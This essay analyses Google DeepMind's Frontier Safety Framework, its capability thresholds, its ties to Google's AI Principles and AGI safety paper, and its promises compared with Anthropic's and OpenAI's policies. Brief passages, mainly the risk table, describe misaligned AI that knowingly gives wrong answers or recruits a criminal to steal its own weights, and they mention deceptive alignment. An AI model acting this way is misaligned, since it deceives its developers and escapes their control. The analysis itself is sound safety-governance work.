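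A bigger problem with the buffer is that to set a warning 6x below a CCL, testers have to know where the CCL lies on the compute scale before any model has reached it. Scaling laws are good at predicting a model's general performance, but much worse at predicting when it will acquire a particular skill, such as planning an attack on a power grid. Google wrote only that it would choose tests it was "confident" a model would pass in time, and it did not explain why it chose six rather than four or ten. The 6x figure is precise, but it is measured from a guess about where the CCL lies. Outsiders could at least have checked that guess against events, whereas the current framework gives no figures for its buffer.

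### Google's own doubts

Google has always been open about the weak link between its thresholds and harm. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had selected its CCLs to be conservative and that "it is not clear to what extent CCLs might translate to harm" in the real world. Google DeepMind removed that sentence from version 3.0, but wrote there that its assessments would often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. The same admission is in version 3.1.

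The 2025 caveat concerns whether Google had put the thresholds in the right place, and the later one concerns how Google interprets a particular model's results. The change makes sense because Google had redefined the thresholds in between. Under version 2.0, a model reached the CBRN threshold if it could significantly assist a poorly resourced actor with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Since version 3.0, the model has to give uplift that results in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so Google now has to estimate the harm to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

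The new definition is better in one respect, since it addresses what people worry about. But it makes the decision depend mainly on the weakest evidence. Two careful teams with the same test results would probably have agreed under the old wording on whether the model helped with laboratory procedures. Under the new wording, they could disagree about the threshold because one team thinks such attacks are likelier than the other does.

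"Evidence-based" is a fair description of how Google measures abilities, but too generous for the thresholds as a whole, which are expert judgements informed by experiments.

### The argument from young science

The immaturity of the science is also Google's main reason for treating the framework as provisional. In version 1.0, it cited "the nascency of the underlying science" to explain why it needed to refine its CCLs. Google has never set out the full argument in one place, but its statements and practice fit together like this:

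1. The science of severe AI risk is young.
2. Fixed rules would build the mistakes of a young science into the system.
3. So the rules should be provisional.
4. So the company should be the one to revise them.

The science is clearly young. Google's estimates of harm and cost are uncertain, and its manipulation researchers had to correct some of their published results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The correction is to their credit, and it illustrates why nobody should treat early findings as final.

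The claim about fixed rules is right for thresholds and tests. If a regulator had made those 50 hacking challenges the permanent standard in 2025, the standard would have become useless as soon as models could solve most of them. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers replacing benchmarks with harder ones for this reason. But some rules depend very little on the state of the science. A rule that a company must publish its test results before release, or let outsiders examine its safety case, would be just as sound if the CBRN threshold turned out to be in the wrong place. The science is young, which is a reason to keep thresholds and tests provisional, but not these duties.

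Uncertainty can also be a reason for stricter rules. If Google doesn't know exactly where the danger starts, it can set the thresholds lower and accept some unnecessary delays. It did this when it chose conservative CCLs for version 2.0, and the 6x buffer had the same purpose.

The fact that the thresholds are provisional does not show that the company should be the one to revise them. A regulator, a standards body or a group of companies could do it instead. The newsletter *Framework for frontier AI and dawning of a new age* quotes a proposal for an American standards body to test frontier models, similar to FINRA, which regulates brokers under federal oversight. Independent technical experts would sit on its board, and most of the money would probably come from industry. The proposal calls for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", so the body's rules would be as provisional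 as Google's. The body doesn't exist yet, but the proposal is coherent, which is enough to show that the argument also needs the premise that the company is better placed than anyone else to revise the thresholds.

The best argument for that premise is that only the developers have the models and the data. Google can test a model without its safeguards months before anyone outside has used it. The 12,000 cyber cases came from Google's own threat intelligence. For the ML R&D thresholds, some of the most important evidence is how much AI is speeding up Google's own research, which outsiders can't see. Models also change so fast that if a standards body took a year to revise a test, the model it was revised for might no longer be in use.

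This is a good reply, and it shows that Google has to be closely involved. But Google can share access, and to some extent it already does. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3. The hacking challenges came from an outside firm, and Akbulut and colleagues published their testing protocols so that others could use them. The acceleration data is harder to share because an outsider would need to see confidential records, though auditors routinely do.

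The data also gives Google no special standing to decide how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind says in version 3.1 that its decisions about mitigations involve "balancing safety with innovation", and it justifies some of its security levels by the downsides of stricter ones. Experiments can show how often a safeguard fails, but not how many failures are worth accepting for a faster release. Google knows more than anyone about its models, but it would also bear much of the loss from a delay and only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Those incentives are a reason to involve someone else in the decision, however young the science is.

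## How the framework fits under Google's AI Principles and its 2025 AGI safety paper

In all four versions of the framework, Google writes that it complements the company's other safety practices and enables innovation "consistent with our AI Principles". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 also refer readers to a research paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Since Google decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, the principles and the paper are the natural places to look for a standard that it has to apply.

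### The AI Principles before and after February 2025

Google published the AI Principles in 2018, apparently in response to an employee revolt over Project Maven, according to Bicheno's *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* (2025). Project Maven was a US defence programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

In the first part of the original text, Google listed its aims, beginning with "Be socially beneficial", and committed to proceeding where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. In the second part, it listed applications it ruled out. Design Principles FTW's *Google AI Principles* (2024), a copy from a year before the revision, includes an introduction in which Google describes the Principles as work to "establish specific application areas we will not pursue".

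The list had four entries: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Under the first entry, Google would still go ahead with a risky technology if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but it had said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, however large the benefits.

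Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the same day. Quartz compared the old promise with the new wording, in which Google promises human oversight, due diligence, and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The Principles now have three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

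Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes as core to the Principles the pursuit of work where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". So Google kept the test it had always applied to most of its work, but dropped its exceptions to that test.

Google released version 2.0 of the framework on the same day as its new AI Principles and announced both in one post, *Responsible AI*, by Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. The post's section on the framework comes directly before its section on the Principles. Two news reports on the change to the Principles, Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) and Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*, also mention the framework update.

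Hassabis and Manyika gave technological and political reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into something billions of people use, and bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had meanwhile published common standards. Hassabis and Manyika also described a global competition for AI leadership, thought that democracies should lead, and wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security". Their post didn't mention weapons or surveillance.

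Critics objected to both Google's silence and the new wording. Bicheno remarked that Google hadn't highlighted the change but plenty of media had spotted it anyway. Jikguard's *Google releases responsible AI report while removing its anti-weapons pledge*, a repost of an article by Radhika Rajkumar, makes the more substantial criticism that the new text "seems vague enough" for Google to reconsider weapons work without appearing to contradict itself.

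Google's point about general-purpose technology has some merit. A ban on weapons is easy to apply to a targeting system but hard to apply to a language model that a defence ministry uses for both translation and planning strikes. But that is an argument for narrowing the list, and Google could have kept the ban for custom-built weapons. In the same post, Google says it will consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on widely available technology.

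The point about democracies explains the deletion better, and it is a political judgement. This matters for the framework because Google usually attributes its revisions to learning. In the foreword to the 2025 report, Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, wrote that the updated Principles "reflect what we're learning as AI continues to advance rapidly". Some of the changes may well reflect learning, but Google cited no research finding as a reason for dropping its ban on weapons.

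### The AGI safety paper

Two months later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from AGI. It considers a system that does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper is more than a hundred pages long and gives far more of the reasoning behind its approach than the framework does.

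Shah and colleagues begin by separating severe harm from other harm. For most risks, they think developers should release a technology in stages, watch what goes wrong, and fix it. They warn that premature rules can backfire, and cite airline deregulation as a case where looser rules brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. With severe harm, developers can't wait for the first incident and have to take precautions while the evidence is thin, even though some will turn out to be useless or counterproductive. The paper calls this an "evidence dilemma". Shah and colleagues choose to work now on risks they can foresee and leave the more speculative ones, such as those from superintelligence, until there is more evidence.

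The 2025 AGI safety paper also loosely defines severe harm, which the framework does not. An incident is severe if it is "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A fatal crash in a self-driving car does not qualify, because fatal crashes already happen regularly, but the permanent destruction of humanity does. For anything in between, the paper leaves the question to society, guided by its collective tolerance for risk, because it "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide". Under the framework, however, Google's own staff decide whether a model has reached a CCL, and every CCL but one in the misuse and ML R&D domains depends on severe harm or on how fast AI is advancing.

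Shah and colleagues sort risks into four areas according to what causes the harm: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They focus on the first two.

| Risk area | What happens | Example | Place in version 3.1 of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI cause harm that the developer did not intend | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure | CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation thresholds |
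| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong | Stealth and situational awareness TCL, ML R&D CCLs |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | It overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance | No threshold |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and AI systems interact harmfully, with no single one at fault | Humanity gradually cedes political and economic control to AI | One of the dangers that the ML R&D CCLs mark |

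"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" sets mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe accidents very unlikely. It argues that structural risks need new norms and institutions that a single developer can't supply. These risk areas can also overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

The approach depends on five assumptions:

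- Developers will keep building frontier AI in roughly the current way, by scaling up computing power and data and improving algorithms.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
- Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI that automates research could speed up AI progress, which would automate still more research.
- General abilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as the inputs, such as computing power and research effort, grow fairly gradually.

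Shah and colleagues say that if the first assumption failed because the current way of building AI stopped making progress, much of their research would lose its relevance, but there would also be much less danger. If it failed because a different method replaced the current one, they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

The last assumption matters most for the framework, because Google's alert thresholds and the sixfold buffer in version 1.0 can give a warning only if abilities grow gradually. Google did not state this assumption in that version. Shah and colleagues do, and they defend it with historical base rates and evidence from past AI progress. They assume gradual growth relative to inputs, not calendar time, because AI may speed up its own development.

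The 2025 paper's technical measures against misuse are broadly those Google lists in the framework. Against misalignment, the paper recommends that developers use AI to help people judge answers that are too hard to judge unaided, train on a wider range of cases, and guard against the finished model as they would against an employee who might be a spy.

Shah and colleagues ask readers to take the approach "as exploratory" because safety research is advancing quickly. They call it "a roadmap rather than a solution" and end their summary by stressing that it is a "research agenda" with many open problems. Google has made the same claims about the framework, but they are uncontroversial here because no one decides whether to release a model based on a research agenda.

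*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says fairly little about the framework. Its introduction to the strategy says that Google DeepMind puts the misuse half into practice through the framework, testing whether a model has dangerous abilities and adding safeguards if it does. It doesn't say the same of the misalignment half, although version 2.0 of the framework already had its exploratory section on deceptive alignment. The paper leaves out governance altogether, while calling it "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

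### The links between the documents

"Nesting" is an analyst's word for how the framework fits within Google's other documents, and Google's own terms are looser. In its 2025 progress report, Google writes that the Principles guide its decisions and "inform the development" of the framework. On its *Frontier safety* page, Google DeepMind says it uses the framework "alongside" the Principles. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Richardson and King (2026) call the Principles "north star standards" for research, products and business decisions. Standards of that kind give direction but don't help in judging how much risk is too much.

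Google has linked the framework to its AI Principles in every version, using the same phrase each time. AGORA, a policy database, reproduces the original text in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and now marks that version as defunct. When Google DeepMind announced version 2.0, it added that the Principles would guide its future reviews of the framework.

The framework's link to the AGI paper is much weaker. Version 2.0 came out before the paper and could not cite it. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 each cite it in two footnotes. One follows the list of possible safeguards against misuse and refers to section 5 of the paper. The other follows the list for models at the ML R&D and misalignment thresholds and refers to section 6. In both places, Google writes that its safeguards "may include measures such as" those listed, so staff who design safeguards can draw ideas from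 the paper but are not required to follow it.

The framework omits the paper's five assumptions, its definition of severe harm, and its view that society should decide which harms are severe. Google knew of these ideas, because five people who worked on version 2.0 also co-wrote the paper. Rohin Shah and Lewis Ho were two of the version's five developers, and Allan Dafoe, Anca Dragan and Four Flynn helped to lead the work. The paper's reasoning has probably influenced how Google applies the framework, but outsiders can't hold Google to reasoning that it left out of the text.

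In version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind names structural risks, along with misuse and misalignment, as dangers that may become severe at the ML R&D CCLs. But the section it cites for safeguards covers only misalignment, and Shah and colleagues had put structural risks outside the scope of their paper.

The second problem concerns the framework's central judgement, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Shah and colleagues write that attacks on a model's safeguards can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". They also doubt that training alone can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so they recommend several layers of defence. Google's reviewers can still make a reasonable estimate of the remaining risk, but the paper that Google cites for its safeguards gives them no method for deriving it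 from the difficulty of an attack.

### When the documents disagree

Unlike many commercial contracts, the framework has no clause that settles which document prevails if two of them conflict, so a reader has to work out the answer from the rest of the text.

Suppose a model stays below every CCL and TCL but often gives dangerous advice to teenagers who are thinking of harming themselves. Google would accept the model's risk under the framework, but its other policies would count against release, and the stricter policies would prevail. Google DeepMind says the framework's mitigations cover only the risk at a particular threshold, and that "other risk management and security considerations" may lead to stronger ones.

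The harder case is a model that fails under the framework but passes under the Principles. Suppose it has reached the cyber CCL and specialists think the remaining risk is too high, but executives believe its benefits to medicine substantially outweigh the danger. On a plain reading, the framework prevails, because Google writes that an external release takes place "only after" reviewers have found the residual risk acceptable, and it makes no exception for very useful models.

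But such a conflict would probably never become visible. Google does not define "acceptable" with a number, and it writes in the 2025 report that the executives who make launch decisions also oversee its frameworks and policies. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that expert reviews of its launches are "guided by our AI Principles". A reviewer with the Principles in mind could in good faith let a model's benefits affect how much risk seems acceptable, and the record would then show that the model had met the framework's conditions. A precedence rule would help only if Google also said whether benefits may count in that judgement.

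### Whether the framework inherits the weighing of benefits

Under the Principles, Google weighs a project's benefits against its risks, so a more useful project may carry more risk. The framework works more like a limit on risk, since the main question for a model at a CCL is whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose two models each carry 20 units of expected harm, but one offers 500 units of expected benefit and the other 50. If "substantially outweigh" means ten to one, the first model passes at 25 to one and the second fails at 2.5 to one. If the test is instead a ceiling on harm, both models pass at a limit of 30 units and both fail at 10. Nobody at Google has scores like these for a real model. But the most capable models are likely to be both the most useful and the most dangerous, so a company that weighs benefits against severe risks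 will tend to accept more danger as its models improve, while a company with a ceiling will not.

The text mostly supports the ceiling interpretation. Google DeepMind does not list benefits among the factors for assessing residual risk. Benefits do appear in the general remark about balancing safety with innovation and in the provision for publishing a model's weights. That provision requires only that the benefits outweigh the risks, while the Principles require them to outweigh the risks substantially, so inheriting the Principles would make the framework stricter in this one case.

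In the AGI paper, Shah and colleagues argue for precaution against severe harm. At the end of their discussion of what AGI could do for health, education and science, they also write that giving up such benefits would "require significant evidence", and that "careful cost-benefit analyses are merited" where safety measures would limit them. Google doesn't cite that passage in the framework.

No explicit rule extends the Principles' weighing of benefits against risks to the framework, and the framework's list of factors suggests that Google did not intend it to apply. However, Google applies the Principles to all its AI work and has nowhere exempted decisions about severe risk. Google could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the framework, for instance one saying that no benefit can justify releasing a model whose severe risks exceed the acceptable level.

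### Changing the framework without editing it

A change to Google's AI Principles can change what the framework means without changing its wording. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced version 1.0, in a post with a section headed "Staying true to our AI Principles", innovation "consistent with our AI Principles" excluded AI for weapons. Version 2.0 kept that phrase in February 2025, but by the end of the day it was published, the phrase no longer excluded them. The framework links to the web page where Google keeps the current Principles, so the reference always points to the latest version. The change log in version 3.1 covers only changes to the framework, not changes to the Principles.

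This revision changed which uses of a model Google had ruled out, but it didn't affect the thresholds, since no CCL depended on the list of banned applications. The framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", and the AGI paper defines it as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. A defence ministry that buys a model from Google and uses it as agreed fits neither definition. Before February 2025, the Principles covered such uses for weapons. Since then, none of the three documents has ruled out weapons as a category, although Google still promises to respect international law and has policies on prohibited uses.

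In the AGI paper's discussion of mistakes, a risk they set aside, Shah and colleagues name military applications as one of two settings where an AI's mistake could most plausibly cause severe harm, because competition may lead people to use AI despite the stakes. As one remedy, they suggest banning AI from settings where a few wrong actions could be catastrophic, and they point to statements by US and Chinese leaders that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Google's old ban was broader and had a different motive, but it would have prevented many such mistakes. Two months after Google dropped it, its own researchers suggested something similar for the most extreme cases.

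A future revision of the Principles could be harder to spot. If Google deleted "substantially" from its test of benefits and risks, reviewers who took guidance from the Principles might accept somewhat more risk, and anyone who followed only the framework's version numbers would miss the change. Google writes in the 2025 report that it "established and evolve[s]" the Principles, much as it expects the framework to evolve. Because Google can rewrite both, the framework lacks the fixed rules that can make an exploratory document quite dependable, such as the settled rules on patient consent under which a hospital can try a new treatment.

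The AGI paper is less of a problem in this respect. Google cites it only for examples of safeguards, so a new edition could give staff better ideas but would not change what reviewers must find before a release.

### The safeguards outside the framework

In Google's more favourable account of nesting, the other documents add protection that the framework lacks. In a report to the OECD on how it follows a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI, Google (2025) said that a model may get more stringent mitigations than the framework specifies if they address "a different scope of risks".

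This is right about many risks. Google has content policies on child safety and on suicide and self-harm, a security and privacy framework, and rules on prohibited uses. It also requires extra testing before it opens a product to people under 18. None of the framework's thresholds covers these matters. A model far below every CCL still has to go through those checks, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safety and security measures as a standard part of development, before a model reaches any CCL.

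The main public record of these other layers is the annual report on responsible AI, which Google has published since 2019. Google's *AI Responsibility 2024 Update* (2024) covers the work in four phases: research, design, govern and share. The 2025 edition instead follows a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In it, Google reports that several products, including the Gemini app, are certified under an international standard for managing AI, and that an outside evaluator rated Google Cloud's AI "mature" on its readiness under that standard and the NIST framework. So in some respects, outsiders check the ordinary layers more formally than they check the Frontier Safety Framework. According to the GovAI post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that framework still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

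The favourable account is much weaker for the severe risks the framework covers. Google's condition in the OECD report is that the stronger measures should address different risks, so they mostly operate separately from the framework. A policy on self-harm, for example, does not make the judgement about a model that has reached the cyber CCL any stricter. Google's general security may exceed the level recommended for such a model, which would be a real gain, but Google has not promised this.

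Google's 2026 report describes an AGI Futures Council, a body above the launch process that considers severe risk. Its members are senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council builds on the AI Principles, discusses the long-term risks and benefits of AGI, and gives its views and recommendations to the board and management. A separate launch review forum inside Google DeepMind decides whether to approve each model's release.

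## How stating research differs from making a commitment

Outsiders can accuse Google of breaking a commitment only if it made one. The "exploratory" label does not settle whether it did, because research papers and policies can both contain predictions as well as promises, such as a promise to publish data.

Research framing means presenting a safety framework as provisional findings that the author will revise as knowledge grows, while commitment framing means presenting it as promises that outsiders can hold the author to. Neither term is Google's. Most frameworks mix the two, so the distinction is best applied sentence by sentence.

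### Five kinds of statement

Companies make at least five kinds of statement in these documents, and each fails in a different way.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would count as breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Google expects the framework to "evolve substantially" | Nothing. It can turn out false, and it is dishonest if the author never believed it |
| Stated intention | Google aims to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (version 1.0) | Never trying, or quietly giving up. An honest failure does not break it |
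| Recommendation | Google recommends security level 2+ for models at the cyber CCL (version 3.1) | Nothing, strictly, though an author who ignores the advice is a hypocrite |
| Conditional promise | OpenAI does not deploy a model at its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks | The condition holds and the author does not act as promised |
| Unconditional promise | Anthropic will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | The time runs out and the author has not done it |

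A stated intention can be quite informative if it comes with a date. Google aimed to implement version 1.0 by early 2025, and outsiders could see that it had done so because Google DeepMind announced in February 2025 that it had built the framework into its safety and governance processes. The aim to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute is much harder to check, because an outsider would need to know when Google ran each round of tests and how much that compute had grown between models.

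Readers easily mistake a recommendation for a promise. The summary of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Google as committing to a higher security standard for misuse risks, but in the text Google recommends level 2+ as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply". The mistake is understandable because Google's own conditions for accepting a model's risk refer to the recommended level. But those conditions also allow weaker security if Google has judged it adequate, so Google could keep a model at the cyber CCL under such security without breaking a promise.

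Conditional promises are the most important kind for safety and the hardest to interpret. For example, version 1.0 covers the case where a model's capabilities advance faster than its mitigations. Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests, so it could have kept the promise without stopping anything. But whichever option it chose had to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that nobody deployed a model at a CCL without appropriate safeguards. The promise was fairly firm about the result and left some freedom about the means.

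In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote instead that its response plan "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. This describes a possibility, so Google could not break it. Version 3.0 has no such sentence. Version 3.1 retains the rule that external releases "take place only after" an internal body has found the residual risk acceptable. That is a conditional promise, stricter than the earlier promise in that it offers no alternative. But Google also decides whether the condition holds, so outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

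Google also makes a few unconditional promises, mostly about procedure. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it would update the framework at least once a year, and it published the next version seven months later. In version 3.1, it promises only to review the framework at least once a year, which is an easier promise to keep.

### What the words in the framework add up to

Google has not used the word "commit" in any of the framework's four versions. The table shows hand counts of six words in all their forms, including in footnotes and headings. The larger counts may be off by one or two, and they include unrelated uses, such as the month of May and a colleague named Will in the acknowledgements.

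| Word | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| commit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aim | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| intend | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| recommend | 0 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| may | 16 | 40 | 51 | 68 |
| will | 19 | 16 | 34 | 43 |

Because the document has grown a lot, proportions are more useful than totals for comparing versions. In version 1.0, "will" was slightly more common than "may". In version 2.0, "may" was two and a half times as common as "will", and in the two versions since then it has been about one and a half times as common. "Recommend" did not appear in version 1.0 but appeared thirteen times in version 2.0, when Google began to present some of its mitigations as advice to the whole industry. By this measure, version 2.0 was the least committal of the four, although it was also the first in which Google matched security levels to thresholds.

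Word counts are a crude measure of commitment, though. Some uses of "may" describe the danger rather than how firmly Google will respond, as when a model "may pose heightened risk", while others leave Google free to act differently, as when it "may change" its approach. "Will" also has different uses. Google DeepMind makes a promise when it writes in version 3.1 that it "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of models at the stealth and situational awareness TCL, but an observation when it writes that risk assessment "will necessarily involve" testing general skills such as reasoning. Neither word is the main verb in the two firmest sentences about releases, where Google wrote that it "would put on hold" a model and that releases "take place only after" a review. The growth in "will" does fit the change from a pilot to a working procedure, but identifying what Google has promised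 still requires reading the sentences.

The zeros are the most reliable part of the table. They are probably deliberate, because Google uses the word "commitment" elsewhere. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted the blog post that introduced version 3.0, in which Google called the update part of its "continued commitment" to a scientific approach. That commitment is very hard to break, because Google would have to abandon the scientific approach altogether.

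### The critics of version 1.0

Within days of the framework's launch in May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, observed that Google often used the word "aim" but never "commit." He concluded that the framework contained no commitments and mainly explained Google's plans for testing dangerous capabilities, which he thought were reasonable.

His other complaint was that Google hadn't tied its mitigations to any trigger. Version 1.0 had seven CCLs, five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards, but didn't specify which level went with which CCL. The numbering was also misleading, since a "level 1" mitigation had no connection with a "level 1" CCL. So the document was too imprecise for Google to commit to, even if it had wanted to. Google could have promised to run the tests on schedule, but not to take any particular action in response to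 the results.

Stein-Perlman wanted companies to make hard commitments, describe their more tentative plans, and keep the two clearly apart. He suspected that Google had rushed the document out before the AI summit in Seoul the following week, and he had heard that its safety team had better plans.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the framework shared its basic concept with Anthropic's and OpenAI's: test regularly for dangerous abilities, and apply matching safeguards before going further. But he found Google's gaps between tests large. Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase, and OpenAI at every doubling. For a new model with a hundred times the effective compute of its predecessor, that would mean two rounds of tests along the way at Google, three at Anthropic and six at OpenAI. Mowshowitz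 doubted that OpenAI would really stop that often. His comparison illustrates the trade-off between demanding and believable promises, since he found the most demanding of the three the hardest to believe.

Mowshowitz read the clause about putting models on hold as a promise to halt development and deployment until the safeguards were ready, while Stein-Perlman found no advance commitments about safety practices anywhere in the document. The text doesn't fully support either reading, because Google promised a result but left itself a way to reach it without halting. Google wrote the clause badly, since two careful readers disagreed about whether it was a promise.

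Mowshowitz came to agree with Stein-Perlman that the document was weak and unambitious. He also thought that any framework was far better than none, because people can criticise and improve a plan they can read. This is the strongest argument for presenting the framework as research, and the approach worked to some extent. The recommended security levels and safety case reviews in version 2.0 addressed much of the complaint about triggers. More of the complaint about commitments still applies. The rules are more definite than in 2024, but most of them depend on Google finding something "acceptable" or "adequate".

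### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic is the usual example of commitment framing. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before Google's framework. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, which required stronger protections as models became more dangerous. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its development outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

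Because the policy had requirements, Anthropic could report that it had missed some. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) keeps a review from October 2024 that lists four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading the policy required.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
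- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for, because its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and extended the testing interval to six months. Readers know about the three-day overrun only because Anthropic had made a precise promise, though there is some truth in the cynical view that it relaxed the rule as soon as the rule became inconvenient. The buffer is an even better comparison, because Google also described a sixfold buffer in version 1.0 but would have had no broken requirement to report if it had run into the same difficulty.

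Anthropic removed its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026, less than two and a half years after making it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, argues more fully that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful developer stops while others go on, it says, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

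The argument has some force, but it could have been made just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, because its rivals were racing then too. By the time of the rewrite, the condition for pausing had come closer, and a promise to pause is only tested as that condition approaches. Two weeks earlier, on the same updates page, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

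Anthropic kept some of its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company kept all its existing mitigations and turned some of the more demanding future ones, such as RAND security level 4, into recommendations for the industry. A table in the current policy sets Anthropic's own plans beside those recommendations, which makes the gap between what it will do and what it thinks necessary unusually easy to see. For models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses. It recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, probably including security close to level 4. Stein-Perlman had asked for this kind of separation between plans and recommendations in 2024.

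Anthropic keeps a conditional version of its old promise. If it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The definition of "highly capable" is fairly precise. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled its pace and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Google's acceleration CCL requires only that progress become "substantially" faster than historical rates.

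The condition about competitors removes much of this precision. It would rarely be met in a close race, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is met. The remaining promise is clear about what Anthropic would do, but it covers a situation that will probably not come up.

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had made clear in version 3.1 of its policy that it was free to do this whenever it saw fit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from the same month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers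 are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic was willing, though its policy didn't require it to pause. This is decent evidence that a company can act cautiously without having promised to, but Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes without breaking a commitment.

### OpenAI's rules and its rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is written more like a set of rules than Google's framework. Under the central rules of version 2, published in 2025 and quoted by METR, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks of severe harm. At the higher Critical threshold, the framework requires safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The thresholds are also more concrete than Google's. For example, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice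 with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

Yet in the same version OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

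Those conditions make the clause better than an unconditional permission. The duty to announce an adjustment is especially useful, because outsiders would at least know about it. But the clause also means that the least careful serious competitor can trigger a change in OpenAI's rules. Google may likewise treat weaker safeguards on rival models as a reason to accept a release, and it wrote in version 2.0 that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on other companies. On this point, Google's framework, though presented as research, is quite close to those of the companies that make promises.

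### The promises Google made elsewhere

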